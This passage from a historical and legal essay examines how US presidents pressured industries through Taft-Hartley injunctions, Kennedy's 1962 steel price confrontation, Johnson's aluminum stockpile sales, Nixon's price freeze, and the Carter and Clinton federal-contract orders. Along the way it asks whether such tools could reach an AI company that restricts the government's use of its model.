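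Michael LeRoy and John Johnson, labor relations scholars at the University of Illinois, took a much more critical view in *Death by Lethal Injunction* (2001). They started from a 1978 Labor Department list of emergency disputes and matched each dispute with its executive order and any published court decision. They then compared the judges' findings about the danger of a strike with later economic research. They counted 32 disputes and 27 injunctions, but published totals differ, as the table shows.

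| Source and period | Disputes | Injunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1947–68 | 29 | 25 |
| LeRoy and Johnson, 1947–78 | 32 | 27 |
| LeRoy and Johnson's count plus the 2002 port lockout | 33 | 28 |
| Congressional Research Service, 1947–2023 | 37 | Not given |

The first two counts are consistent. LeRoy and Johnson added two dock disputes in 1971 and a coal strike in 1978. Their five disputes without an injunction include the four in which the government never asked for one. The fifth is probably a 1971 strike at the Chicago grain docks, where a single union local was holding up 35 million bushels of corn and soybeans. The judge refused to treat that strike as a national emergency and criticized the government for trying to give "health" an economic meaning.

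The total of 37 is harder to explain, because the Congressional Research Service gives no list. The agency may have counted some disputes more than once, since presidents sometimes issued several orders in one dispute and the government sometimes went to several courts. The lower total is safer to use because readers can check each case.

LeRoy and Johnson also wrote that courts granted 80 percent of the government's petitions. That understates the government's success, because they counted the four disputes without a petition as defeats. If only the Chicago judge refused, the government won about 27 of 28 petitions. Their count of settlements reached after the 80 days also looks too low. They found nine among 27 injunctions, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics had already found ten by 1968.

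Their evidence on the judges' haste is more convincing. In 1967 a board of inquiry took a single day to investigate a threatened strike at Avco, which made helicopter engines for the Vietnam War, and a judge issued a temporary order two days later. In the 1959 steel case, the trial judge accepted a forecast that about 3 million workers would be idle by the end of December if the strike went on. Two years later, a Labor Department study led by the Harvard professor E. Robert Livernash concluded that people usually exaggerated the economic damage from steel strikes, because customers stocked up beforehand and the mills caught up afterward. A 1970 study of dock strikes reached a similar conclusion.

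These studies weaken the economic case for the injunctions more than the military one. Customers can stockpile ordinary steel sheet before a strike, but it is harder to stockpile unusual alloys for a missile that engineers are still designing. The Supreme Court relied on the military evidence alone.

LeRoy and Johnson go further and argue that the injunctions helped to bring about the long decline of strikes in America. They note that steel had about 100 strikes a year in the 1950s and a little over half as many in the 1960s, but they call their evidence only suggestive. The number had already fallen to 58 in 1958, the year before the injunction, and foreign competition was also weakening the union. Their claim that unions lost in bargaining in nearly every case also fits badly with the 1960 steel settlement.

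### When miners ignored the order

An injunction works only if people obey it, and coal miners twice did not. In February 1950 a court ordered them back to work under the act, but most stayed out. A judge then acquitted the union of contempt because the government had not proved that its leaders were behind the defiance. On March 3 Truman asked Congress for power to seize the mines, and the two sides settled within days. He did not claim inherent power to seize them, as he did with the steel mills two years later.

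The second case came under President Jimmy Carter. About 160,000 miners had been on strike since December 1977, and in early March 1978 they voted down a proposed contract by a wide margin. Carter appointed a board of inquiry on March 6, and three days later a federal judge in Washington issued a temporary order for the miners to return to work. Few obeyed, and the government made little effort to punish those who didn't. On March 17 the judge declined to extend the order. The miners approved a better contract a week later.

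Carter's labor secretary, Ray Marshall, said that the main aim had been to restart bargaining. The order may have helped with that, but it did not produce coal. Carter's officials had reportedly considered asking Congress for power to seize the mines, but they never sent it a bill. The idea had some appeal for the union because a government manager might have offered better terms. A quarter of a century after Youngstown, seizure was still a possible next step, but a president would ask Congress for the power to do it.

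### The 2002 port lockout and the years since

No president used the procedure again for 24 years. In late September 2002, shipping companies and terminal operators locked out about 10,500 dockworkers at 29 West Coast ports, accusing them of deliberately working slowly. President George W. Bush appointed a board of inquiry on October 7. The next day, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the ports to reopen, and later extended the order to the full 80 days. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in November, before the order expired.

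This appears to have been the first Taft-Hartley injunction against a lockout. Formally, it bound the employers, who had closed the ports, but it also required the dockworkers to work at a normal pace. The union suspected that the employers had closed the ports hoping the government would step in.

The Congressional Research Service found that no president had appointed another board by October 2023. Barack Obama's officials discussed one in 2015, during a slowdown at the same ports, but the labor secretary helped the parties settle without it. Joe Biden declined to use the act in October 2024, when dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days, and said he did not believe in it. No later use of the act is known.

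Presidents have had fewer occasions to seek court orders against strikes. The country had 424 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers in 1974 and only 17 in 1999. Presidents have also been reluctant to seek the orders. In 1997 Bill Clinton refused to stop a strike at UPS, which carried about 80 percent of the packages that moved by ground, and said the Taft-Hartley Act applied only when a strike would severely damage the country. A Gallup poll at the time found 55 percent of Americans on the strikers' side and 27 percent on the company's. The next year he stayed out of a strike that had stopped 90 percent of production at General Motors. The legal power is the same as in 1959, but ordering people back to work is now politically riskier for a president.

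### Strikes outside the act

The Taft-Hartley procedure does not apply to federal employees, whom the law forbids to strike. In March 1970 around 200,000 postal workers struck anyway, starting in New York City, and many ignored court orders to return. On March 23 President Richard Nixon declared a national emergency and sent troops to sort the mail in New York. The troops were untrained for the work and moved only part of the mail. The strikers returned within days, after officials promised to negotiate, and Congress later raised their pay and made the Post Office a more independent agency.

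Nixon's use of troops differed from the old seizures because the post offices already belonged to the government and the soldiers stood in for its own staff. The air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 were also government employees. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed about 11,000 who did not. Neither case gives a president any authority over a private company.

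Presidents had repeatedly seized private railroads. Railroad labor disputes come under the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which has its own system of mediation and emergency boards. When that system fails, Congress can impose a settlement by statute. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Wilson v. New* (1917), after Congress averted a strike by giving train crews an eight-hour day and temporarily fixing their wages.

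In August 1963 Congress used the power to stop a national rail strike over plans to remove firemen, whose original job was to tend the boiler, from diesel locomotives. The law sent the main issues to binding arbitration, and President John F. Kennedy signed it hours before the strike was due. The arbitrators let the railroads gradually eliminate most of the firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. In December 2022 Congress went further and set the terms itself. Four of twelve rail unions had rejected an agreement that Biden's officials had helped negotiate, which included raises of 24 percent over five years, and Congress imposed it on all twelve. The House also voted for seven days of paid sick leave, which the unions wanted, but the proposal fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

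Congress has never imposed a settlement in this way in an industry covered by the Taft-Hartley Act. It came close in February 1972, when it passed a law to send a West Coast dock strike to arbitration, but the two sides had already reached agreement. The Congressional Research Service reads *Wilson v. New* as suggesting that Congress could impose terms in other industries if a strike threatened interstate commerce.

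### Why these orders do not reach an AI company's product

Suppose an AI company is operating normally with its staff at work, but will sell the government a model only with restrictions on its use. The president cannot take even the first step under the Taft-Hartley Act, because there is no strike or lockout. A lockout is an employer withholding work from its employees, so the term does not cover a seller that rejects a customer's terms, though a government lawyer might argue that it does. Kennedy could not use the act against the steel companies' price increases in 1962 either, because the mills were running normally.

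The remedy would not fit either. An injunction under the act restores the production that a stoppage interrupted. The steel companies in 1959 already knew how to make the alloys for the missile program and were willing to sell them, so the judge only had to order the workers back. In the AI case the company would already be producing, and the government would want it to produce something else. A judge would have to decide which restrictions to remove, how the altered model should behave and how to test whether the company had complied. Making those decisions would be close to running an industry, which Frankfurter and Harlan thought courts could not do.

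The act could matter if an AI company's own staff stopped work, for example to protest a military contract. It could apply even if they had no union, because it defines a strike to include any concerted stoppage by employees. The government would have to show that the stoppage affected a substantial part of an industry. Judges have interpreted this requirement generously, as in the American Locomotive case, which concerned a single plant. If the armed forces depended on one developer's models, a judge might well accept that a stoppage there met the requirement.

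Even then, the order would last only 80 days, and researchers could still resign because the act bars courts from making an individual work without consent.

Presidents therefore used injunctions instead of seizure to stop strikes, but injunctions gave them no power over an owner who refused the government's terms, as Sewell Avery had.

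## Kennedy's 1962 confrontation with the steel companies over prices

In April 1962, almost exactly ten years after Truman seized the steel mills, President John F. Kennedy clashed with the same companies over their prices. He had no strike to stop and no price controls to enforce, so he turned to jawboning, which means pressing a company to change its conduct through public criticism and implied threats, without a legal order. The companies gave in after three days, but people have disagreed since about how much credit Kennedy deserves.

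### From the wage settlement to the retreat

Kennedy had been trying to hold steel prices down since September 1961. He sent identical letters to the heads of twelve steel companies, asking for stable prices and writing that "the clear call of national interest must be heeded". Roger Blough, the chairman of U.S. Steel, replied coldly. Time magazine reported that he disputed Kennedy's claim that steel prices set the pace for the whole economy.

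The union was more cooperative. In its January 1962 guideposts, Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers had asked unions to keep wage increases in line with productivity. Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg then pressed the steelworkers to accept a settlement worth about 10 cents an hour, which Time's *The Day of the Bear* describes as roughly matching an assumed productivity gain of 2.5 percent. U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, the two largest producers, signed on April 6.

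Kennedy and Goldberg had told both sides that a modest settlement was meant to keep prices stable. But they never asked the companies to promise stable prices, because Kennedy thought that would be improper. Blough could therefore say truthfully that he had broken no agreement, while Kennedy felt that the companies had let him talk the union into restraint and then taken advantage of it.

On the afternoon of April 10, Blough telephoned the White House to ask for an appointment. At the meeting, he handed Kennedy an announcement that U.S. Steel would raise its prices by about $6 a ton, or 3.5 percent, starting at midnight. By Kennedy's account, the newspapers already had the announcement.

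Five other large companies announced the same increase the next day, and Kennedy denounced them all at a news conference that afternoon. During the night, FBI agents began contacting reporters. On April 12, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, ordered a grand jury investigation. Blough defended the increase on television that day, and National Steel raised its prices too. On the morning of April 13, Inland Steel said it would not raise its prices, and Kaiser Steel later said the same. Bethlehem then withdrew its increase, and U.S. Steel did the same about two hours later.

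The table lists the actions of the twelve companies that had received Kennedy's letter and of the smaller Pittsburgh Steel. The times come from *JFK Attacks the Steel Industry* (Alexander 2017), an investor's account that mistakenly lists Kaiser among the companies that withdrew their price increases.

| Company | Raised prices | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | April 10 | Withdrew the increase on April 13 at 5:25 p.m. |
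| Bethlehem | April 11 | Withdrew it on April 13 at 3:21 p.m. |
| Republic | April 11 | Withdrew it on April 13 at 5:57 p.m. |
| Jones & Laughlin | April 11 | Withdrew it on April 13 at 6:37 p.m. |
| Youngstown Sheet & Tube | April 11 | Withdrew it on April 13 at 9:09 p.m. |
| Wheeling | April 11 | Withdrew it on April 14 |
| National | April 12 | Withdrew it on April 13 at 7:33 p.m. |
| Pittsburgh | By April 13 | Withdrew it on April 13 at 6:26 p.m. |
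| Inland and Kaiser | No | Announced on April 13 that they would not |
| Armco, Colorado Fuel & Iron, McLouth | No | Had not announced an increase when the others retreated |

### Blough's case for the increase

Blough argued that the relation between U.S. Steel's costs and its prices had needed correcting for some time. He said the company had to invest in better ways of making steel to keep up with its competitors, and that it owed a duty to its stockholders as well as to the public. *'The Big Steal' That Failed* (1962), in the auto workers' union newspaper *UAW Solidarity*, quotes his defense while mocking it. The industry had not raised its prices generally since August 1958. The chairman of National Steel said that higher costs since then would have justified an even larger increase, but that competition ruled it out.

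Kennedy answered that labor costs per unit of steel had been about the same in 1961 as in 1958, and that the main raw materials had become cheaper. He added that the industry had paid out more than $600 million in dividends in each of the past five years.

Steel profits were low, as Blough said, but Kennedy had a better explanation, which was that the mills had been running at less than two-thirds of capacity. He estimated that the price increase would add about $260 million or $270 million to the industry's profits, while running at 85 or 90 percent of capacity at the old prices would add $500 million. Higher prices would not have helped fill the idle mills, and might have sent more customers to foreign suppliers. Still, Blough was right that somebody had to pay for modernization. Kennedy agreed, and was asking Congress for a tax credit for new equipment.

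### Kennedy's means of pressure

Kennedy began by criticizing the steel companies publicly. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) called the price increases a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest". He contrasted "a tiny handful of steel executives" with reservists who had left their families and servicemen dying in Vietnam. Veteran White House reporters could not remember a president attacking businessmen so harshly, according to Papers Past's *Steel Prices Increased*, a news agency report from the time. The White House said that almost three-quarters of the first 500 telegrams it received supported him.

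Kennedy's claim that the increase would add $1 billion to the cost of defense is doubtful, because that is almost four times what he later said the whole industry would gain in profits from it. The estimate makes sense only if the steel increase set off price rises throughout the economy, which Blough disputed.

National Steel raised its prices the day after the speech, and no company withdrew an increase for almost 48 hours. The speech's effect on companies that had not yet decided whether to raise prices is harder to judge. Any company that followed U.S. Steel after April 11 knew that it was joining a group the president had just condemned on national television.

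The grand jury was a more concrete threat. A conviction could bring a fine of $50,000 for each offense and a year in prison for the officials responsible, according to Papers Past's *Steel Price Rises*, another agency report. Robert Kennedy also asked whether U.S. Steel was so dominant that the government should break it up, but that would have required a separate civil suit. In London, The Spectator's *This Man* (1962) called the grand jury "pure bluff" because the industry had beaten similar charges when it was more concentrated. The government would have had trouble winning, because companies may lawfully copy a competitor's price and prosecutors would have had to prove that the steel companies had agreed on theirs. But the threat of prison was credible, since seven executives of electrical equipment companies had gone to jail for price-fixing the year before.

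The FBI interviews were part of the same investigation. Newspapers had quoted Bethlehem's president as saying, shortly before U.S. Steel's announcement, that there should be no price increase. Bethlehem then raised its prices and said the papers had misquoted him. If he had opposed an increase and changed his mind overnight, prosecutors had good reason to ask why, but agents woke some of the reporters in the middle of the night to question them about it. Kennedy later said he had not known they would. The interviews produced no known evidence of an agreement and gave his critics their best example of excess.

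Federal steel orders gave Kennedy less leverage than one might expect. At the news conference, a reporter who put government purchases at about a million tons asked whether the government could refuse to pay the new price. Kennedy replied that its choice was "somewhat limited" because nearly the whole industry was raising prices. A million tons was also less than 2 percent of the mills' yearly shipments, though defense contractors bought more on the government's behalf. The Defense Department still announced that it would shift orders to companies that had kept their old prices. *JFK and Steel, Bush and Oil* (Bradford 2008), relying on a 1963 book by the journalist Roy Hoopes, reports that Lukens Steel received the whole order of plate for three submarines, which the department would normally have split with U.S. Steel and others. The order was worth a few million dollars and U.S. Steel's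 yearly sales were over $3 billion, so it could matter to U.S. Steel only as a warning about later contracts.

Bethlehem had more to fear from such a warning because it also built ships for the Navy. It was the first company to withdraw its price increase, but it never publicly linked that decision to its Navy work.

Kennedy's officials also telephoned executives and directors of companies that had not yet raised their prices. An undersecretary of commerce called an old school friend who was vice chairman of Inland. By the official's own account, he explained the government's view and did not ask what Inland would do. Other officials made similar calls to Kaiser and Armco. The Washington lawyer Clark Clifford met Blough for the president and told him that Kennedy might be in office for years, and that U.S. Steel would find it very hard to do business in Washington after such a break.

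Congress mostly made promises. Committees in both houses announced inquiries, but according to The Press' *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat* (1962), Senator Estes Kefauver subpoenaed the cost figures of 12 steel companies only after U.S. Steel had backed down. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee had three bills ready, one of which would have let the president delay a general price increase in a basic industry for 80 days, as the Taft-Hartley Act let him delay a strike. None became law.

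### Why the companies gave in

*Kermit Gordon and Walter W. Heller Oral History Interview* (Gordon and Heller, 1972) gives an account from inside the White House by two men who were then members of the Council of Economic Advisers. Gordon had kept notes. Just after noon on April 13, Kennedy met his advisers to discuss a bill that would cancel the price increase for 90 days while a board reviewed it. Gordon found him "subdued, cautious" and plainly against the bill. Senator Robert Kerr had told Kennedy that Congress would pass it only after a bloody battle. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that the bill gave the board no standards to apply, so the board might well side with the companies. Archibald Cox, the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, thought doing nothing would be worse. Kennedy asked for a final draft but did not commit to sending it.

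Three hours before he won, Kennedy did not seem to think he was winning. He had already given his speech, ordered the grand jury and threatened to move defense orders, but none of these steps had visibly swayed any company that had raised its prices. The important new event that day was Inland's announcement.

U.S. Steel attributed its retreat to the day's competitive developments and the "removal of a serious obstacle to proper relations between government and business". Kennedy gave a similar explanation at his next news conference, on April 18. He said his administration had raised the public interest with the companies, several of them had refused to raise prices, and competition had then led the others to back down.

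A year later, Time argued that the market would have defeated the increase even if Kennedy had kept his temper. Demand was weak, and the mills had been quietly giving discounts of 1 to 5 percent for much of the past year. Imports had grown by a million tons in 1962, and other materials had replaced two million tons of steel.

By a rough calculation, the five holdouts could have taken about 9 percent of the other companies' sales. Together they had about 15 percent of the industry's capacity, and if they were running at two-thirds of capacity like the rest of the industry, they could have raised output by half. The losses would have been heavier around Chicago, where Inland competed with some of U.S. Steel's largest mills, and on the West Coast, where Kaiser was based. U.S. Steel had only about a quarter of the national market and could not have charged more than the holdouts in those places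 for long.

Market forces explain why the increase was fragile, but they explain less well why the companies abandoned it within three days. Weak demand usually leads to discounts that spread customer by customer over months while the official price stays the same. It was also unusual for five of the twelve largest producers to hold back, since the industry had normally moved together after a general increase. Inland's chairman said that raising prices at that time was not in the national interest. He may also have had a commercial reason, because Inland was more profitable than most of its competitors and needed the increase less.

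Kennedy's pressure probably worked mainly through the companies that had not yet raised their prices. His speech and the telephone calls gave Inland and Kaiser a political reason to hold their prices, and they lost nothing by doing so. Once they had decided to hold, Bethlehem and U.S. Steel faced a loss of customers as well as a hostile government. If all twelve companies had raised their prices on April 11, Kennedy would probably have had to choose between a bill he disliked and a public defeat.

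The economist Milton Friedman was at a conference in Pittsburgh that afternoon, laughing at the president's predicament and telling people it would teach the country that "exhortation doesn't work". Ten minutes later he heard that Bethlehem had backed down. According to Gordon's notes, Friedman then thought the retreat was a national tragedy because it would reinforce the false idea that exhortation works.

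### Power without legal authority

Kennedy claimed no authority over steel prices, and said on April 18 that the government had no power to set them and that such a power would be undesirable. His critics thought the lack of authority made his conduct worse. The Wall Street Journal, in an editorial that Time reprinted in part, complained of "naked political power, ruthlessly used". Friedman said the episode showed how much of the power needed for a police state existed in Washington. Blough told his shareholders on May 7 that he could not understand how the government could serve the national interest by trying to control competitive prices in peacetime, "through force of law or otherwise".

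No court ever considered these complaints because Kennedy, unlike Truman, did not act through an order that a judge could cancel. If he had ordered the companies to restore their old prices, they would have had a strong case under Youngstown, because no law allowed such an order. But the president may criticize a company, the attorney general may investigate a suspected conspiracy, and the Defense Department may buy from a cheaper supplier. Each step had its own legal basis, and the companies could not sue over their combined pressure.

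The columnist Murray Kempton admired Kennedy's performance but put the objection most sharply. In *That Damned Cowboy*, Kempton (1962) took Kennedy's friendliness toward Blough after the retreat as a sign that the Justice Department would now go easier on the industry. He asked whether the laws of the United States "are to be enforced only when its President loses his temper". If the government had evidence of price-fixing, it should have acted before the price increase and continued afterward; otherwise, it was using a criminal investigation to bargain over prices.

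Kennedy insisted that the grand jury would continue, but no charges over the April increase are known. Later that month, another grand jury in New York indicted U.S. Steel and three other companies on antitrust charges. Time reported that investors took this for revenge, and steel shares fell sharply. The investors were probably wrong, since the case apparently came from an older investigation of steel forgings. But Kennedy had linked antitrust enforcement to a price dispute so publicly that the government could no longer bring an ordinary case against a steel company without raising suspicion of revenge.

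The objection to the defense orders is weaker, because taxpayers would expect the Defense Department to move an order to a cheaper supplier. The objection would have been stronger if the department had refused to buy from U.S. Steel after the company restored its old prices, but nothing suggests that it did.

### The price increases of 1963

The victory damaged Kennedy's relations with business. Businessmen feared that he would confront other industries next, and a sharp fall in the stock market on May 28, 1962 made relations worse. Alexander blames Kennedy for much of the steel industry's later decline, but by his own figures the industry had already lost more than 100,000 jobs between 1958 and 1960, and share prices had been falling since December 1961. Gordon and Heller recalled that the administration avoided further confrontations for the rest of the year, partly to repair relations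 with business and partly because a weak economy had replaced inflation as the main worry.

In April 1963, almost exactly a year after the first confrontation, Wheeling Steel announced price increases averaging $6 a ton, but only on selected products that made up less than half of its output. Kennedy took two days to respond. According to *The Strength of Steel* (Mitchell, 2013), White House tapes of his meetings show that avoiding a second confrontation was a high priority. Kennedy then said that he opposed a general increase but that "selected price adjustments up or down" were compatible with overall stability. He added that this time the government had not given its word to the union.

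Lukens, which had received the submarine order in 1962, was next to raise some of its prices. On April 16 U.S. Steel announced increases averaging nearly $5 a ton on products that made up 29 percent of its sales. The Press' *U.S. Steel Sets Price Rise Pace* (1963), drawing on the New York Times, reported that officials were worried but felt powerless. They thought Kennedy had used up his power in 1962.

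Heller remembered a more active policy. He said that he and Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric met secretly with U.S. Steel in a hotel suite, went through the planned increases item by item, and bargained them down to roughly a third or 40 percent of the original figure. He was speaking nine years later and could not say whether the company had asked for more than it expected to get. The officials who told the newspapers they were powerless may not have known about the talks.

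In a memo to Kennedy on April 17, 1963, Heller estimated that prices would rise by 3.3 percent on the affected products, and by 1.4 percent on the industry's total sales, if the companies settled on the smallest increase any of them had announced for each product. The companies had given up a general increase of 3.5 percent in 1962, so by this estimate they had recovered about two-fifths of it within a year. They made further selective increases in autumn 1963.

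Kennedy's success was partly nominal. He held down the official prices, but many customers were already paying less, and they might have continued to do so even if he had let the 1962 increase stand.

### When jawboning works

Comparing 1962 with 1963 suggests that Kennedy's success depended on the kind of price increase as well as his determination. U.S. Steel's 1962 announcement covered every product, came four days after the union had signed, and gave him one conspicuous decision to attack. In 1963 the companies chose products with strong demand and weak foreign competition, so customers had fewer ways to avoid the increase. They also announced it in pieces over several days, and it was much harder to arouse the public over the price of a single product such as galvanized sheet.

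Kennedy also benefited from the fact that a price increase is easy to reverse. U.S. Steel could comply by issuing a short statement, and everyone could see at once that it had. He did not need the company to make a new product or share control of its mills. Jawboning would probably have been much less effective if he had wanted the companies to build a new kind of mill, because executives can agree to that in public and then proceed slowly.

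These conditions only partly fit an AI company. A developer that insisted on restricting the government's use of its model could drop a restriction from a contract almost as quickly as U.S. Steel dropped its price increase, although retraining the model would take longer. The government could also turn to a competitor that accepted its terms, as the Defense Department turned to Lukens. But Inland's decision threatened U.S. Steel's sales to every customer who wanted cheaper steel, while a rival AI developer that accepted the government's terms would take only the government's business. The first company's other customers would have no particular reason to leave, and some might even prefer a supplier that keeps its restrictions. A president would then have to rely much more on the government's own purchases and on the threat of further action.

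## Guidelines, controls and federal contracts as pressure, 1964 to 1996

After 1962, presidential pressure on companies over prices became an ordinary part of economic policy. Lyndon Johnson used it against several industries. Richard Nixon instead imposed compulsory controls under a law Congress had already passed. Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton wrote their policies into federal contracts, and in 1996 a court ruled that Clinton had exceeded his authority.

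### Johnson and the aluminum companies

Johnson inherited Kennedy's guideposts, which covered both wages and prices and measured productivity by the national trend in output per hour of work. An industry whose productivity grew at the national rate was to keep its prices steady. Industries with faster productivity growth were to cut prices, and those with slower growth could raise them. The Council of Economic Advisers (1967) gave the example of a worker who earns $2 an hour and makes five units in that time, so labor costs 40 cents a unit. If pay and output per hour both rise by 3 percent, the labor cost stays at 40 cents a unit.

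The guideposts had no legal force, and at first they contained no number. In 1964 the Council of Economic Advisers printed a table showing that productivity had grown an average of 3.2 percent a year over the previous five years, and that figure became the accepted limit for wage increases. By 1966 the same calculation gave 3.6 percent, but the Council (1966) kept the limit at 3.2 percent. It argued that five years of unbroken growth had inflated the average, and that the long-term trend was only slightly above 3 percent. This was reasonable, but unions could fairly complain that the government had dropped its formula as soon as it would have allowed larger raises.

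In the autumn of 1965, three aluminum producers announced they would raise the price of the basic metal from 24.5 to 25 cents a pound, or about 2 percent. Johnson thought Kennedy's public attack on the steel industry had been a serious mistake, according to Time's *Prices*, and he said nothing in public. The White House instead announced a meeting about selling aluminum from the government's strategic stockpile, and officials told reporters that the president was furious.

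The government owned 1.4 million tons more aluminum than it needed for emergencies, while the industry could make 2.7 million tons a year. Officials first proposed to sell 100,000 tons. Alcoa, the largest producer, then joined the price increase, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubled the amount to 200,000 tons, while denying that the sale had anything to do with prices. Alcoa's negotiator vowed to keep the increase, and McNamara let it be known that the government would sell 300,000 tons. Alcoa's president, John Harper, hurried to the Pentagon the same day. Time reported that he telephoned McNamara at 8:35 p.m. on November 10 to say Alcoa would cancel its increase. The other companies soon canceled theirs.

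McNamara's denial is hard to believe. The Miller Center's log entry for a White House recording, *Conversation with Buford Ellington and John Harper, November 8, 1965* (1965), lists both the release of stockpiled aluminum and a possible price rollback as subjects of one telephone call.

The price increase of half a cent a pound, or $10 a ton, would have brought the industry about $27 million a year. The threatened sale equaled 11 percent of the industry's capacity. But the threat was limited because the law required the government to sell at market prices, and the mills were already running at full capacity without meeting domestic demand, so buyers might have absorbed much of the extra metal. The government could do more damage by giving its aluminum to defense contractors, who would then buy less from the producers. After Alcoa retreated, McNamara announced that his department expected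 to buy 300,000 to 400,000 tons in 1966, about twice as much as in 1965.

In return, the companies got a much slower stockpile sale than McNamara had threatened. Under the final agreement, they would buy at least 100,000 tons a year over 10 to 12 years, with a ceiling of 200,000 tons a year if defense needs grew.

Some government economists admitted that aluminum, which was earning only 4.9 percent on its investment, had as good a case for higher prices as any industry. Johnson apparently chose it as a warning to the steel companies, but the warning had limited effect. Around the end of the year, Bethlehem raised the price of structural steel by $5 a ton. The government had no steel stockpile to sell, so Johnson could only criticize the company and ask for a meeting. U.S. Steel then announced a smaller increase, along with price cuts on other products. When the aluminum producers tried again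 a little over a year later, Johnson's chief economic adviser merely called the increase ill-timed, according to Time. By then the wage guidepost had also collapsed, because striking airline mechanics had won raises of about 5 percent a year in the summer of 1966.

### Nixon's price freeze

In August 1970 Congress passed the Economic Stabilization Act as part of a law renewing the Defense Production Act. The Stabilization Act let the president issue "such orders as he may deem appropriate" to stabilize prices, rents, wages and salaries. Nixon had opposed the bill and said he would not use it, according to Time. On August 15, 1971, he used it to freeze almost all prices and wages for 90 days.

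This was a far wider intervention than Truman's, but Nixon had the statute that Truman lacked. Financial History (2021) recounts that the meat cutters' union sued, arguing that Congress could not give the president such power. A special three-judge panel rejected the claim in October. Judge Harold Leventhal reasoned that earlier price-control laws gave the act's broad words a known meaning, and that officials would have to follow the standards they set for themselves.

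Nixon's economists gave their reasons for the freeze in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act* (1972). They feared that companies would take voluntary guidelines as a sign that compulsory controls were coming, and would raise prices while they still could. They also thought appeals for restraint had lost most of their force. But by the report's own account, steel companies had cut their early 1971 price increases by about a third after public criticism, which is some evidence against that view.

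Nixon had already used federal construction money to put pressure on the building trades after an appeal failed. In December 1970 he asked contractors and unions for a plan to restrain costs and got none. In February 1971 he suspended the Davis-Bacon Act, which sets wage standards for federally funded construction. Within about five weeks the industry had accepted a board to review its wage agreements, and he restored the act. First-year raises in new union contracts fell from an average of 19 percent in 1970 to about 11 percent.

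The freeze worked while it lasted. Consumer prices had been rising at an annual rate of 4 percent in the three months before it, and rose at 1.7 percent in the three months to November. Industrial wholesale prices, which had been rising at a 6.5 percent rate, fell slightly. The government enforced the freeze with a few thousand officials, many of them part-time helpers from the tax service, and took only eight cases to court.

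Nixon followed the freeze with controls that let companies pass on higher costs as long as their profit margins stayed within set limits. The roughly 1,500 largest companies needed approval before raising prices. He loosened the rules in January 1973, froze prices again that June when inflation surged, then removed the controls industry by industry until the act expired on April 30, 1974.

Blinder and Newton (1981), in *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, estimated how much the program lowered prices. They used the share of consumer prices under control each month to estimate how prices would have moved without controls. They left out food and energy, whose prices had jumped for other reasons. By February 1974, controls had lowered other prices by 3 to 4 percent. Companies then raised prices quickly, leaving them between zero and 2 percent below where they would otherwise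 have been. Most of the double-digit inflation in these prices during 1974 came from the removal of controls.

The estimate is rough because Blinder and Newton had to fill gaps in the record with some guesswork and assumed that every industry had fallen equally far behind. Earlier studies had reached conflicting results. But the estimate fits the steel companies' behavior after 1962, when they recovered part of their lost increase within a year. Nixon had complete legal authority, but his controls mostly delayed the price increases.

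### Carter's contracts and the Kahn case

Inflation had returned by 1978, but Carter lacked Nixon's power to impose mandatory controls. When Congress created the Council on Wage and Price Stability to monitor inflation, it specified that the law did not authorize such controls. On November 1, Carter ordered the council to issue voluntary standards. Companies were to keep price increases half a percentage point below their recent average and annual wage increases at or below 7 percent.

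A company that wanted a federal contract above $5 million had to certify that it was complying with the standards. If it broke them, an agency could cancel the contract and the company could lose the right to future ones. Officials could waive the penalty if the product was essential to national security and no other supplier was suitable, if the penalty threatened the company's survival, or if the company agreed to comply and lower its price. The program covered about $50 billion of purchases, or 65 to 70 percent of federal contract spending.

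The Justice Department had advised in *Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949* (1978) that the president could do this. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, disagreed and won in the trial court. In June 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision by six votes to three in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). Lawyers call the case Kahn, after Carter's inflation adviser.

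Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright first set Youngstown aside, because Carter relied on a statute, the Procurement Act of 1949, and claimed no inherent power. The act lets the president set policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing, and Wright read those words broadly. Presidents had used the act for years to forbid contractors to discriminate by race or age, and Congress had not stopped them.

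Wright wrote that the ruling did not "write a blank check for the President". He still required a close connection between the president's order and savings for the government, and he found one. He reasoned that contractors who held down their prices would charge less on negotiated contracts, and that if the program slowed inflation across the economy, the government would pay less for everything. Agencies might sometimes have to turn away the lowest bidder, but the president could reasonably expect the savings to outweigh the cost. Wright also held that the standards remained voluntary, since nobody has a right to a government contract.

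Judge George MacKinnon answered in dissent that Congress had passed the 1949 act to fix a disorderly system of buying and storing supplies. He found nothing in its history about managing the economy. Like Justice Black in the steel case, he thought the order read like a statute that Congress had never passed.

MacKinnon identified the main weakness in Wright's argument. The government buys so much that almost any policy expected to lower costs across the economy can also be expected to lower the government's own bills, so the required connection rules out very little. The savings did not clearly appear, either. Consumer prices rose by about 13 percent in 1979, and in December 1980 Congress's audit office concluded that the standards had no discernible effect on inflation.

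### Clinton's order and the Reich case

Since 1938 the Supreme Court has let employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay. A bill to end the practice died in the Senate in 1994. In March 1995 Clinton tried to achieve part of the bill's aim by executive order, telling Labor Secretary Robert Reich to exclude companies that permanently replaced lawful strikers from federal contracts above $100,000. The Justice Department relied on Kahn, and Clinton argued in the order that such replacements prolong disputes and deprive the government of experienced workers.

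A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996). Judge Laurence Silberman, who had taken part in Kahn as a lawyer for members of Congress, wrote the opinion. He held that courts could review the order and that it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs bargaining between unions and private employers. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the Procurement Act would otherwise have authorized the order. In his *Statement on the Circuit Court Decision on Replacement Workers* (1996), President Clinton still defended the order as serving "the economic and efficient administration of Federal contracts".

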